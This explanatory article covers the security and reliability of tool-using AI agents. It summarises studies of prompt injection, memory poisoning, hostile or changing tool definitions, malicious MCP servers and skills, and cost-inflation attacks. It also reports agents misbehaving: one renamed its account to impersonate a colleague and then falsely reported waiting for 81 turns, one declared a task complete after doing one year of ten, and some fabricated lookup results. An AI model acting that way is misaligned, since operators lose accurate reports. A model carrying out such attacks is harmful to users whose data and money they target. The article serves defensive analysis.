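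The best model in that test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, completed 38.6% of its runs in October 2025. LLM Stats' *Toolathlon*, a public leaderboard for the same benchmark, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 59.9%, and Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5. In the original results, failures clustered by task. If every run had an independent 38.6% chance of success, Claude 4.5 Sonnet would have passed all three attempts at about 6% of the tasks and at least one attempt at 77%. The actual figures were 20.4% and 51.9%. The model passed some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, so retrying a failed task helps less than it would if runs were independent.

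Some failures in the Tool Decathlon came from calls the agent never made, which the formula doesn't account for. One task required a ranking of pop singles for each year of the 1940s. Grok Code Fast 1 worked for 66 turns, finished 1940, noted that the same steps would work for the other years, and declared the task complete.

The formula also treats all calls as equally important, but a wasted web search usually does no lasting harm. Only 60 of the invoice agent's 300 calls change the accounts. If only errors in those 60 calls mattered, the chance of at least one would be 6% at one error per thousand calls, instead of 26%. The 6% figure is too low, because a misread email can also spoil the entry that depends on it.

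Wang and colleagues describe an extreme case, a run in which only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent. In a simulated software company, the agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed. The renaming and the misdirected message both went through, so an operator who looked only for failed calls would have missed them.

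### Where errors enter long runs

Wang and colleagues used that run as an illustration. For their main study, they examined 95 other failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions, and looked for the earliest error that led to each failure. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, this error occurred a median of 18% of the way through. Across all 95 runs, it was a wrong decision made with adequate information in 42% of cases, and in 26% the agent had made something up, such as the result of a lookup it never performed. The error was a fault in a tool interface or the outside environment in only eight runs.

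By this account, unreliable services start few of the failures, at least in question-answering work. The agents' handling of evidence is a bigger weakness. In 72% of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the failure became visible, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response completely removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept working from the same false premise.

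This limits how much an operator gains by rolling an agent back, as one would a database. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated the mistake.

Claude, a language model, annotated the records, and the study has no independent human annotation of the same records for comparison. In 59% of the 88 runs that already had human labels, Claude chose a step within one step of the labelled one. The runs were also far shorter than 300 calls, with medians of 33 steps in one system and nine in another. In 92 of them, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study offers little evidence about payments or messages that go wrong.

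A text search, which doesn't depend on the annotation, showed that the model provider's content filter had crashed 26 of one system's 58 runs. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written, so an operator who read only the answers would have mistaken the crash for an error by the agent.

Errors can also occur in the final answer. In 77% of the failed 20-subtask runs that Wan and colleagues analysed, the agent left the simulated service in the correct state but then gave a wrong or incomplete answer. Nearly all of these runs came from two of the nine simulated services, so the pattern may reflect those tasks more than agents in general. An invoice agent that failed this way would book all 60 invoices correctly but report the wrong total.

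### Cost as a failure

An agent can complete its task and still fail by costing too much. Model providers commonly charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, and the model rereads its context at every step. If each response adds *r* tokens and the agent makes one call at a time, the model reads *r* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens of earlier responses over its first *n* steps. At 500 tokens per response, that is about 22 million tokens for 300 steps and 90 million for 600. Because doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the reading, ordinary detours and repeated queries can make a long run expensive, although trimming the context and getting discounts for repeated text reduce the cost.

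An attacker can also drive up the cost deliberately. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that inflated the cost of a query up to 658 times, a figure Tech Times reported in June 2026 in *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash*. Zhou and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls a tool server but cannot alter the model, the harness or the user's request. The attacker wants the agent to reach the right answer, but only after making far more calls, and longer ones, than it needs. They compared normal and hostile servers on 464 queries with six models.

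The largest increase was for Mistral Large, whose average output on one set of queries rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. Llama 3.3 wrote more on the other set, 81,830 tokens, but this was a smaller increase, 315 times its normal 260. The smallest increase for any model was about 66 times. In 76% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and the set of queries, the agent ran up the cost and still completed the task. Models that screened the runs for unsafe behaviour flagged fewer than 3% of them. The attack also roughly halved the speed of other work on the same machines.

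The multiple of 658 covers only output tokens, which are just part of a bill. It is high partly because 87 tokens is a very short answer. The experiment used an emulator with prepared tool responses, and each query needed only one tool. Limits on tokens or calls cap the cost, but the agents often used most of what the limits allowed.

A second experiment suggests that more than one method can cause the problem. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) used 14 malicious tools to raise token use by up to 142.4 times without any single step looking abnormal. Settings that make a model write more concisely did not reliably prevent the increase.

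For the invoice agent, the multiple would depend on how many calls the attacker could inflate. Suppose the agent normally writes 100 tokens per call, or 30,000 in a run. One exchange-rate lookup inflated as much as Mistral Large's average query would nearly triple the run's output. If the attacker inflated all 60 lookups this much, the agent would write about 3.5 million tokens, or 115 times the normal amount, unless something stopped the run first. The online shop's checkout has no comparable weakness, because its code fixes how many times it requests a price.

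## Whether the agent can trust the responses it reads

Conventional web services also have trouble with responses from other companies' programs. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, put "Unsafe Consumption of APIs" tenth on its 2023 list for APIs. According to the release notes quoted in Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks*, the entry was added because attackers had started to look for weaknesses in the outside services that a target uses.

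According to OWASP's *Unsafe Consumption of APIs*, developers tend to trust data from another company's API too much, checking it less strictly than data from users, especially when the company is well known. By OWASP's criteria, a service may be vulnerable if it contacts other APIs over an unencrypted channel, uses their data without checking it, follows redirects blindly, sets no limit on the resources it spends on a response, or sets no timeout. A programmer can fix all of these in an agent's harness just as in a web service, except the unchecked data, because much of what an agent reads has no fixed form to check it against.

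### What a web service does with a response

A conventional program extracts only the fields it expects from a response. It can also check that an exchange rate is a number with a valid date, and reject a rate that differs by more than 10% from yesterday's. *api10 2023 unsafe consumption of apis*, a guide for developers, recommends treating data from another company with the same suspicion as data from a user, and having that company specify what its responses may contain.

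Some fields, such as a supplier's name, have to hold free text, which makes SQL injection possible. Parameterised queries prevent it. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder and supplies the name separately. Because the structure of the command is already fixed, the database stores the text as a name even if it contains SQL.

Neither defence depends on detecting attacks. The program can safely store an undetected hostile sentence because nothing in the program will act on it.

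### Why the remedy does not carry over whole

An agent's harness can filter the exchange rate in the same way, but not a supplier's email, because the agent reads the email to learn its contents. A format check can confirm that the email has a sender, a date and a body, but the body may contain anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, points out that even valid inputs may carry hostile instructions.

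The model then receives the email in the same stream of text as its instructions. Harnesses label the parts so that a model can in principle distinguish a user's request from a tool's response. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured models' internal activity and found that models infer who is speaking largely from a text's style, even when its label identifies a different speaker.

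In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published the best-known argument that this weakness may be permanent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* warns security professionals against treating the two problems alike. A database already handles commands and data differently, and parameterised queries enforce that difference. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", meaning that the model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Detecting attacks, marking data as data and training models to prefer real instructions are all attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks.

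He concludes that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He therefore advises organizations to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and says a language model may be the wrong tool if they can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection, when many websites came to depend on databases before their owners had dealt with the problem, and attacks peaked around 2010. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of that decade.

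A model that only predicts the next token could still learn to predict very different continuations for an instruction from its user and for the same words in an email. The question is whether anyone can guarantee that it will always do so.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that nobody can, for models of the usual design. Such a model turns each token into a list of numbers, its representation, and uses the same conversion for instructions and data. Suppose an ideal observer sees one representation and must guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with both equally likely. The observer's smallest possible error rate is

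*P* = ½(1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two groups of representations differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. With TV at 0.98, the observer is still wrong 1% of the time. Instructions and emails share words such as "you" and "should", so their initial representations overlap and the error can't be zero.

The rest of the proof concerns how the model uses these representations. Untrusted text feeds into the same calculations that determine the model's tool calls. An attacker can express the same message in endlessly many ways, so training, which covers only finitely many examples, cannot include them all. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee that its decisions about tools depend only on what an outside text means, not on how it is encoded.

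This result gives no failure rate, so it is compatible with a model that fails once in a billion attempts. Pant and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the two groups overlap in the later stages of processing, where the model has combined each word with its context. Their guarantee would also not be enough for safety, since a model that obeyed every hostile email, however encoded, would satisfy it. The proof does not apply to designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, block untrusted text from the calculations that matter, or leave decisions about tool calls to a program outside the model.

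### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers who train models reply that a defence can be worth having even if it isn't guaranteed to work. OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the application's developer, the developer outranks the user, and the user outranks any text from a tool. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule as a procedure. The model starts with all possible responses and narrows them by applying each source's instructions, from the highest rank to the lowest. It ignores any instruction that would leave no acceptable response.

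Taken literally, the rule may not stop the invoice agent from obeying an email that asks it to send a copy of the order to a new address, because that request doesn't necessarily conflict with anything the company or the user wrote. The operator therefore can't rely on the ranking alone and has to state in advance what the agent must not do.

To train for the hierarchy, Guo and colleagues had one model write conflicting low-priority messages, test them on the model in training, and revise them. A simple program checked whether the model in training followed the higher-priority instruction. This training raised the average score of GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, from 84.1% to 94.1% on 16 tests of the hierarchy. The share of prompt injections the model resisted rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal set of fixed injections, but only from 88% to 91% on a public set. The training also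 made the model's replies in ordinary chat slightly less popular.

People who could adapt their attacks still made the models fail in some tasks. OpenAI paid 127 testers, with bonuses for success, to try to make the models break higher-priority rules, such as keeping a PIN secret. They succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. When a second copy of the model checked each response, the figure fell to 7.1%. The tasks involved simple conflicts between instructions rather than hijacked agents with real tools, so these percentages don't reliably predict how often an invoice agent would fail. They do show that training helps a good deal, and that a model that blocks every fixed attack can still fail against a persistent person.

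Another approach changes the model itself. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives every token two representations, one for instructions and one for data, with the second made by rotating the first by a fixed angle. The harness chooses between them based on where the text came from, so nothing an outsider writes in an email can change how it is marked. In tests on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, this reduced successful indirect injections from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another. The models had not been trained to resist attacks, so combining the method with such training might do better. But the marked data still enters the same calculations as the instructions.

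*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) tags each instruction in the prompt with an identifier and trains the model to carry out only the one that the prompt explicitly invokes, with up to three competing instructions as distractions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say the general difficulty with such labels is making them "semantically effective rather than merely decorative".

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past separation that depends on the model. It also objects that complete separation would make agents safer but much less capable, because agents are useful partly for following instructions they find along the way, such as a web page's explanation of how to use an unfamiliar API. Web browsers face a similar problem when a page loads code from another site, but a browser knows which address the code came from and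 can confine it. An agent often can't tell who wrote a sentence, and has no equally reliable way to limit what the sentence affects.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. David C recommends marking external text to make injection harder, and Guo and colleagues don't claim to have eliminated it. It is sensible to assume, when judging an agent's exposure, that a well-trained model will follow some hostile instructions, though few.

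### False data that contains no instruction

Even with perfect separation of instructions from data, false data could still cause harm. An email falsely stating that a supplier's bank account has changed contains no instructions, but an agent responsible for keeping payment details up to date may enter the new account. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that false data can end up in the arguments of a tool call even when the model ignores every outside instruction.

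False data can mislead an agent through many kinds of statements in emails and web pages, and nobody has written checks for most of them. It can also mislead a web service, but only through a few fields, and the service's programmer can write a check for each.

Models are not very good at doubting the responses they read. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with a web search, a program that runs code, and a second language model as an assistant. When the tests replaced correct responses with plausible false ones, the agents adopted the false content, on average, more than a third of the time for every tool and 68.0% of the time for web search. They often adopted false answers to questions they had answered correctly without tools. In some runs, the model's written reasoning contained doubts about the response and even the right answer, yet the agent passed the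 false answer to the user, rarely with a warning. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents also accepted responses uncritically when tools merely malfunctioned.

Instructions to verify responses reduced the problem for all three tools, and the agents remained about as accurate when the responses were correct. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compared agents that received correct, misleading or no feedback from their tools, and found that persistently misleading feedback can leave an agent worse off than no feedback. Telling the agent to be sceptical helped only modestly in that study, and when the agent asked the tool again, it often returned to the answer it would have given without the tool. The invoice agent has a single source of exchange rates, so if that source returns a false rate, a second request would probably return the same one. Checking a different source would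 be more useful.

A dishonest tool can also behave well until the agent trusts it. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility with 1,970 test episodes. In each one, an agent tries a tool three times and then proposes a final call, which a detector must allow or refuse. The hostile tools give believable responses during the trials and do harm only if the final call meets certain hidden conditions. Closely matched safe episodes are included for comparison. A filter that searches each response for hostile instructions may find nothing, because no single response needs to look suspicious.

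The best detector, a small language model trained on such episodes, reads a summary of the trials together with the details of the final call. It allowed 4.2% of the harmful calls and refused 5.0% of the safe ones. Yan and colleagues combine the two error rates in a score,

*G* = max(0, 100 − 2*A* − 1.5*R*),

where *A* is the percentage of harmful calls allowed and *R* the percentage of safe calls refused. The detector scored 84.2, an average over five rounds of testing in which the scores ranged from 60.8 to 100.

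On 9,216 episodes with unfamiliar tools from other collections, the score fell to 56.9. The detector refused 25.5% of the safe calls, which lowered its score by 38 points. It allowed only 2.4% of the harmful ones, no more than it had with familiar tools. If the invoice agent's 60 entries were all legitimate, a detector with these error rates would wrongly stop about three of them if the tools were familiar and about 15 if they were not. Somebody would have to review those 15 every month and might start approving them without looking.

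The detector also lost much of its advantage over a simple classifier based on word frequencies. The classifier scored 55.2 on the original episodes, 29 points behind the detector, and 50.3 on the unfamiliar ones, less than seven points behind. Models without special training did badly. When asked to judge the original episodes, GPT-5.4 refused 80% of the safe calls and still allowed 22% of the harmful ones.

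Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the episodes instead of collecting them from real deployments, and that real agents can do more than execute or refuse. They also consider the unfamiliar episodes simpler than a fully hidden attack in real use, so the 2.4% miss rate may understate how often the detector would miss such attacks.

### Text that the agent saves for later

Deng, Gui and Zhang observe in *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) that a temporary attack can give the attacker lasting control of an agent through the notes it keeps between runs.

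*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, describes an attacker who controls only the content of one tool response in one session, not the user's requests or any later response. The response becomes part of that session's record, and the agent saves some of the record to its memory *M* when the session ends. Before session *t*, the memory system selects the content *c*ₜ = ρ(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ) that seems relevant to the new request *x*ₜ and places it in the context. The attacker's text can then influence a task that the attacker never saw.

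*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether outside documents could make assistants save invented facts about their users, and whether the assistants later retrieved those facts and acted on them. It reports that assistants saved the false facts at rates of up to 99.8% with GPT-5.5 and up to 95% with Kimi K2.6. The whole attack may succeed less often, because the retrieval and action steps can still fail.

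*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average success rate of 50.46% for memory attacks on two agents. It attributes the attacks' persistence to agents retrieving memories without checking where they came from. It also found that existing defences against prompt injection don't solve the problem. A filter that checks incoming emails for instructions may miss a poisoned note that looks like an ordinary fact about a supplier, and the agent later reads that note from its own memory. Notes on how to carry out a task are the most dangerous kind, because they directly govern what the agent does.

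An attacker can tamper with an agent's memory without direct access to it. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), anything the agent sees that can influence what it saves is part of the attack surface. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real case involving ChatGPT's Mac app, which had a feature for remembering users' preferences. A single encounter with a prompt injection in a document or website could plant instructions in that memory, after which the app continuously sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

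Memory undermines the invoice agent's defence of clearing its context after each invoice, which had reduced the combinations of an outsider's text and a later entry from 3,660 to 120. If the agent saves a note after the first invoice and reads its notes before the second, one supplier's email can again affect another supplier's payment. If nobody deleted a false note from January, it would still be available for all 660 entries from February to December. A web service can store false data for just as long, but its code determines what that data can affect.

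### Who wrote the invoice agent's responses

An operator can estimate the exposure of a run by sorting its responses by author and form.

| Responses | Who wrote the text | Form | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 supplier emails | Anyone who knows the address | Free text | Instructions, false statements, false notes in memory |
| 60 web pages | The supplier, or anyone able to post there | Free text | The same |
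| 60 exchange rates | An outside service | A number, if the harness extracts it | A false rate |
| 60 order records | Mostly the company's own staff | Fixed fields, some with free text | Outsiders' text that staff copied in |
| 60 confirmations of entries | The company's accounts system | A short status message | Outsiders' text repeated from the entry |

The last two rows show why a response's location isn't enough to decide whether to trust it. An order record comes from the company's own database, but its comments field may contain a paragraph an employee pasted from a supplier's email. The harness can keep any instructions in the exchange-rate responses from reaching the agent by passing on only the number. It has no equally simple remedy for the emails and web pages, which make up 120 of the 300 responses.

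Suppose that 1 in 10,000 outsider texts is hostile and that the model follows 1% of the hostile ones. Both numbers are invented. Each text then has a one-in-a-million chance of a successful attack. A thousand runs contain 120,000 such texts, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 11%.

The agent would read about 12 hostile texts over those thousand runs and most likely follow none of them. This kind of estimate suits hostile text scattered across the web with no particular victim in mind, but even then it assumes that the texts are independent. If all 12 were copies of one text, the model might follow nearly all of them or none. The chance of any success would then be closer to 1% than to 11%, but one successful text could affect a dozen runs.

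Neither number holds when an attacker targets this company. The attacker can send as many emails as they like, so the share of hostile texts is no longer a background rate. If each email has a 1% chance of succeeding, 100 emails have a 63% chance of at least one success, and a busy invoice address may receive that many without anyone noticing.

The 1% figure doesn't hold either, because an attacker can learn from failures. When OpenAI's testers attacked the trained version of GPT-5-Mini, only 0.4% of their attempts succeeded, but they succeeded in 11.7% of tasks because they averaged 52 attempts per task. Guo and colleagues also trained a model to attack it automatically, and the attacking model's success rate started low and rose during training. An operator who measured only the early attempts would have underestimated the danger.

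According to David C, an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so defenders may be able to spot early attempts from failed tool calls in the logs. This helps only if the attacker experiments on the company's own agent, because practising on another copy of the same model leaves nothing in the company's logs until the first real email arrives.

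## Whether the tools themselves can be trusted

A tool can affect an agent that never calls it, because the tool's definition, usually written by its publisher, is already in the agent's context. The model relies on that definition to choose a tool and decide what to send it, but can't check the definition against the tool's code, as Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*.

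A web service also runs code that outsiders wrote. The online shop's programmer picks a software library, writes the code that calls it, and can pin it to one version so that it doesn't change until somebody updates it. The pinned version may still contain something harmful. But only the programmer reads the library's description, so the description can't make the running program call the library more often or send it more data.

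An operator can pin a tool in the same way if it runs as a package on the operator's own machine. If the tool runs on the publisher's server, the publisher can change its code and definition at any time. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found no tool definitions in any of the 72,606 version records in the public registry of MCP servers, so a version number in that registry doesn't identify the text that the model will read.

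### Definitions that mislead

A tool's description can be wrong without anyone intending harm. Shi and colleagues used a language model to compare descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers, and found mismatches in 9.93%. Most of the mismatches came from a small share of the servers. The code often could not do everything described, and some descriptions left out side effects. In one illustration, a weather tool also stores each city the user asks about and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have a harmless reason for this, or may have forgotten to update the description.

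An operator who has the source code can make the same comparison. If the tool runs on someone else's server, the operator sees only the definition, the requests and the responses, which may not reveal that the server keeps a copy of each query.

In tool poisoning, a publisher deliberately writes instructions for the model into a tool's definition. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. Each test added one hostile definition to a server's legitimate ones, gave the agent an ordinary request, and recorded the tool calls it proposed. An attack counted as successful only if the agent used a legitimate tool to do the harm, such as reading a private file or sending an email to the wrong person, so the hostile tool itself never had to run.

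Across 1,348 test cases and 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for o1-mini. Attacks that changed an argument in a call the user had asked for succeeded most often, at 46.7%, perhaps because the call still looked like what the user wanted. Every model explicitly refused in fewer than 3% of cases. Most failures occurred because the model ignored the hostile text. In another 18.9% of failures, the model tried to call the hostile tool itself, so the success rate understates how often the tool definitions misled the model.

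Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often easier to attack because they follow instructions better. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B from 14.0% to 41.8%. The effect of size was less consistent, since the larger Qwen3-14B resisted attacks better than Qwen3-8B with reasoning on or off.

Hostile text written for tool responses rarely worked when placed in tool definitions. On Qwen3-8B with reasoning, it succeeded in 0.1% of cases, compared with 41.8% for text written for definitions. Wang and colleagues suggest that a response stands out because it is the newest text in the context, whereas a definition is one of many. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent that resists hostile emails will also resist hostile tool definitions.

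These attacks are hard to trace from a call log. The log contains a familiar tool with valid arguments, but the cause is in the definition of a different tool, which may not appear in the log. An operator can find the cause only by keeping a copy of the definitions the model received.

*MCPTox* tested models from 2025 or earlier, so its percentages are a poor guide to current models. Its attacks also followed fixed patterns, and Wang and colleagues did not optimize them against any particular defence, though a determined attacker might.

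### Definitions that change after approval

A publisher can also replace a tool's definition after the operator has read and approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, the protocol doesn't verify the integrity of tool definitions, and current clients don't alert users when one changes. The operator could compare each new definition with a saved copy, but this wouldn't detect a change to the server's code that left the definition the same.

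Among 8,900 servers with more than one published version, Kraishan found that 51.1% had changed their registry description, software packages or network address between versions. In 40.6%, a description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same, and 370 servers moved to a different host under the same name. Many of these changes are probably innocent, such as a clearer description or a new hosting company. Servers that changed a description or destination but kept the same identifiers had about three times the odds of a serious weakness in their code. But only 56% of the scanner's findings held up in a hand-checked sample, and Kraishan didn't run any of the servers.

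The registry contains no tool definitions, so the census couldn't count changes to them. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed registry entries for 89 days, doesn't count those changes either.

*ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical calls to live tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools' responses changed, although every server's recorded version number stayed the same. At least one of these tools reports current conditions, so its responses should change, and the result isn't evidence of tampering. But it does mean that an unchanged version number doesn't guarantee that a tool will behave as it did before.

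A tool's definition can change in the middle of a task. WebMCP is a new protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to a visiting agent, and the list of tools can change while the page is open. Many pages load scripts from other companies, such as advertisers. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) assumed that an attacker controls one of those scripts. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: searching for articles, sending a sales report, completing a purchase and updating a driver. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the hostile tool and task data reached the attacker.

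| What the attacker's script did | Attack success rate | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Put a hostile tool in place of a genuine one (two variants) | 94% and 100% | 18% and 17% |
| Added a tool with a misleading definition (three variants) | 36% to 61% | 81% to 85% |
| Added a tool with a neutral name and description | 0% | 81% |

Older models failed every time against replaced tools, and newer ones failed nearly every time, since an agent has little reason to doubt a tool with the expected name. The choice of model mattered more when tool definitions were misleading. In one variant of that attack, Claude Opus 4.6 never called the hostile tool in 40 runs, while the attack succeeded in 35% of runs with GPT-5.4 and 72% with Gemini.

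Misleading tool definitions succeeded less often than replaced tools, but they would be harder to notice. A replaced tool usually stalled the task, which would alert an operator, although the stalls partly reflect how Lee and colleagues built the replacements. When a definition was misleading, the agent generally finished the job but leaked the data along the way. The log would contain an extra call that looked like a normal step. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether users would notice it.

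Misleading tool definitions worked better early in a task. One variant succeeded in 82% of runs when the tool appeared before any sensitive data, and in 28% when it appeared just before the final action. The timing results for replaced tools are harder to interpret because replacement in a separate test always worked if it was complete before the agent started and never worked later, yet the main experiment reported 94% success for replacements made during the session. The experiments used software that imitates the browser feature, so results in an ordinary browser may differ.

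### Tools that contain harmful code

A tool can have an accurate definition and still contain harmful code. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026) describe postmark-mcp, an email package that behaved correctly for fifteen releases. An update then added a single line that secretly copied every outgoing email to an attacker, and the package reached hundreds of organizations before it was removed. Pinning one of the first fifteen releases would have kept an operator safe, but careful review at installation would not have helped if the operator then accepted updates automatically.

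Automated scanners are supposed to find such code. *MalTool* tested six of them on tools with 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, including stealing credentials, deleting files and tying up the processor. These were 1,300 purely malicious tools written by coding models and 5,727 real tools with harmful code inserted. For comparison, the scanners examined 4,846 real tools, presumed harmless, from 1,147 code repositories. Models with their safety training intact also produced working malicious tools, at an average of one to four cents each for the commercial models.

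The table gives results for four of the scanners and for all six together, averaged over the types of behaviour and the repositories.

| Scanner | Tools with inserted harmful code that it missed | Presumed harmless repositories that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal, a general malware service | 99.7% | 0% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 63% | 0.6% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 63% | 38% |
| Bandit, a checker for insecure Python code | 14% | 63% |
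| Any of the six | 8% | 66% |

An operator who used all six scanners would catch most of the harmful tools but have far too many alarms to investigate. If 10 of 1,000 packages were harmful, the scanners would at these rates flag about nine of the 10, along with about 650 harmless ones. Some of the correct flags are also accidental, because a scanner that flags most real tools will flag many altered ones whether or not it detects the harmful part. The six scanners together missed about 26% of the purely malicious tools.

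A few of the presumed harmless tools may be malicious, but two researchers inspected 200 flagged ones and found no explicit malicious behaviour. The harmful tools came from a laboratory, so the miss rates may differ for tools written by criminals. The results also assume the scanner has the code. If a tool runs only on its publisher's server, nobody else can inspect the code, and the operator has to judge the tool by its behaviour.

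A tool's code alone may not show whether the tool is safe. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, describe two email tools with identical code, one safe and one that leaks a password. The tools differ only in the description that tells the model how to write the message, so a reviewer would have to examine the code and the description together.

Criminals have already used marketplaces to distribute malicious add-ons for agents. The agent system OpenClaw can be extended with skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code, and ClawHub is the main marketplace for them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign on ClawHub that the company Koi Security disclosed on 1 February 2026. The malicious skills imitated popular ones, had inflated download counts and ratings, and stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. By 5 February, investigators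 had traced at least 1,184 of them to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. An account only had to be a week old to publish, and nobody verified who owned it.

Other counts differ widely. Koi's audit found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 and later raised the number to 824, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026). *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports only 76, because its researchers confirmed each case by hand and didn't have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. They also counted copies of the same skill separately, so the number of malicious skills is a poor guide to the number of attackers.

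Most of these attacks resembled ordinary malware. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3% contained instructions for the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite first. A careful operator could see those instructions before following them, but the extra line in postmark-mcp was visible only in the code.

### Tools that interfere with other tools

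A hostile tool can also get data through the agent's other tools. *Les Dissonances*, a study by Li, Cui and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describes tools presented as helpers for another tool, for instance to prepare its input or check its output. The agent then calls the helper just before or after the genuine tool. The helper can change the genuine tool's input if it runs first, or the result if it runs second. Either way, it can request data that the agent has already collected.

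The agent passes on this data itself, so the helper needs no direct access to the other tool. Models also tend to use an available tool instead of their own knowledge. GPT-4o mini could convert company names into stock symbols unaided, but it still called a helper to do it.

Li and colleagues collected 281 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular kits for building agents, and tested the 66 that they could set up without paid accounts or elaborate preparation. For each tool, an automated system created hostile helper tools and ran them with an agent on suitable tasks, making five attempts for each position.

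| Outcome | Tools affected, out of 66 |
|---|---|
| The agent called the helper alongside the genuine tool | 50 (about 75%) |
| The helper obtained data related to the genuine tool | 48 (about 72%) |
| The helper altered the genuine tool's input or output | 45 (68%) |

The 75% figure is the share of tools for which at least one attempt succeeded, not the success rate of individual attempts. With GPT-4o, attempts to get the agent to call a helper before the genuine tool succeeded 75.2% of the time, and attempts to get it to call one afterwards succeeded 42.4% of the time. The rates for the smaller Llama 4 Scout were 25.9% and 13.5%, partly because it often got the intended order of the tools wrong.

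Existing defences against prompt injection made little consistent difference in a test on ten of the tools. They look for instructions that don't belong in a task, but a helper's description and output can fit the task. In one run, a helper changed the stock symbol for Netflix to the one for Nike, and the agent looked up a real price for the wrong company. The operator's log would have contained two successful calls and a plausible number, so somebody would have had to compare the symbol with the user's request to find the error.

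An agent can also choose a hostile tool over a genuine one. In 30 searches, an agent running Qwen2.5 always passed over an ordinary Google search tool for a rival whose description stressed speed. The order in which tools are listed can matter too, since Llama 3.1 tended to call whichever came first.

### What each connected tool adds

Each tool adds a definition to the context, and each new publisher is another party the operator has to trust. If each publisher independently had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of supplying a hostile definition, the chance of at least one hostile definition would be 4.9% with five publishers, 18% with 20 and 63% with 100. The calculation counts publishers rather than tools because 20 tools from one company all depend on that company being trustworthy.

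Tools can also be dangerous in combination even when none of them is hostile. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers and found that 27.2% offered at least one tool that an attacker could use in a chain of calls. That figure does not measure successful attacks on working agents.

Wang and colleagues have measured the danger from tools that are never called, using hostile tool definitions that worked through legitimate tools. The mere presence of an extra tool did not lead any agent to call it when Lee and colleagues added one with a neutral name and description.

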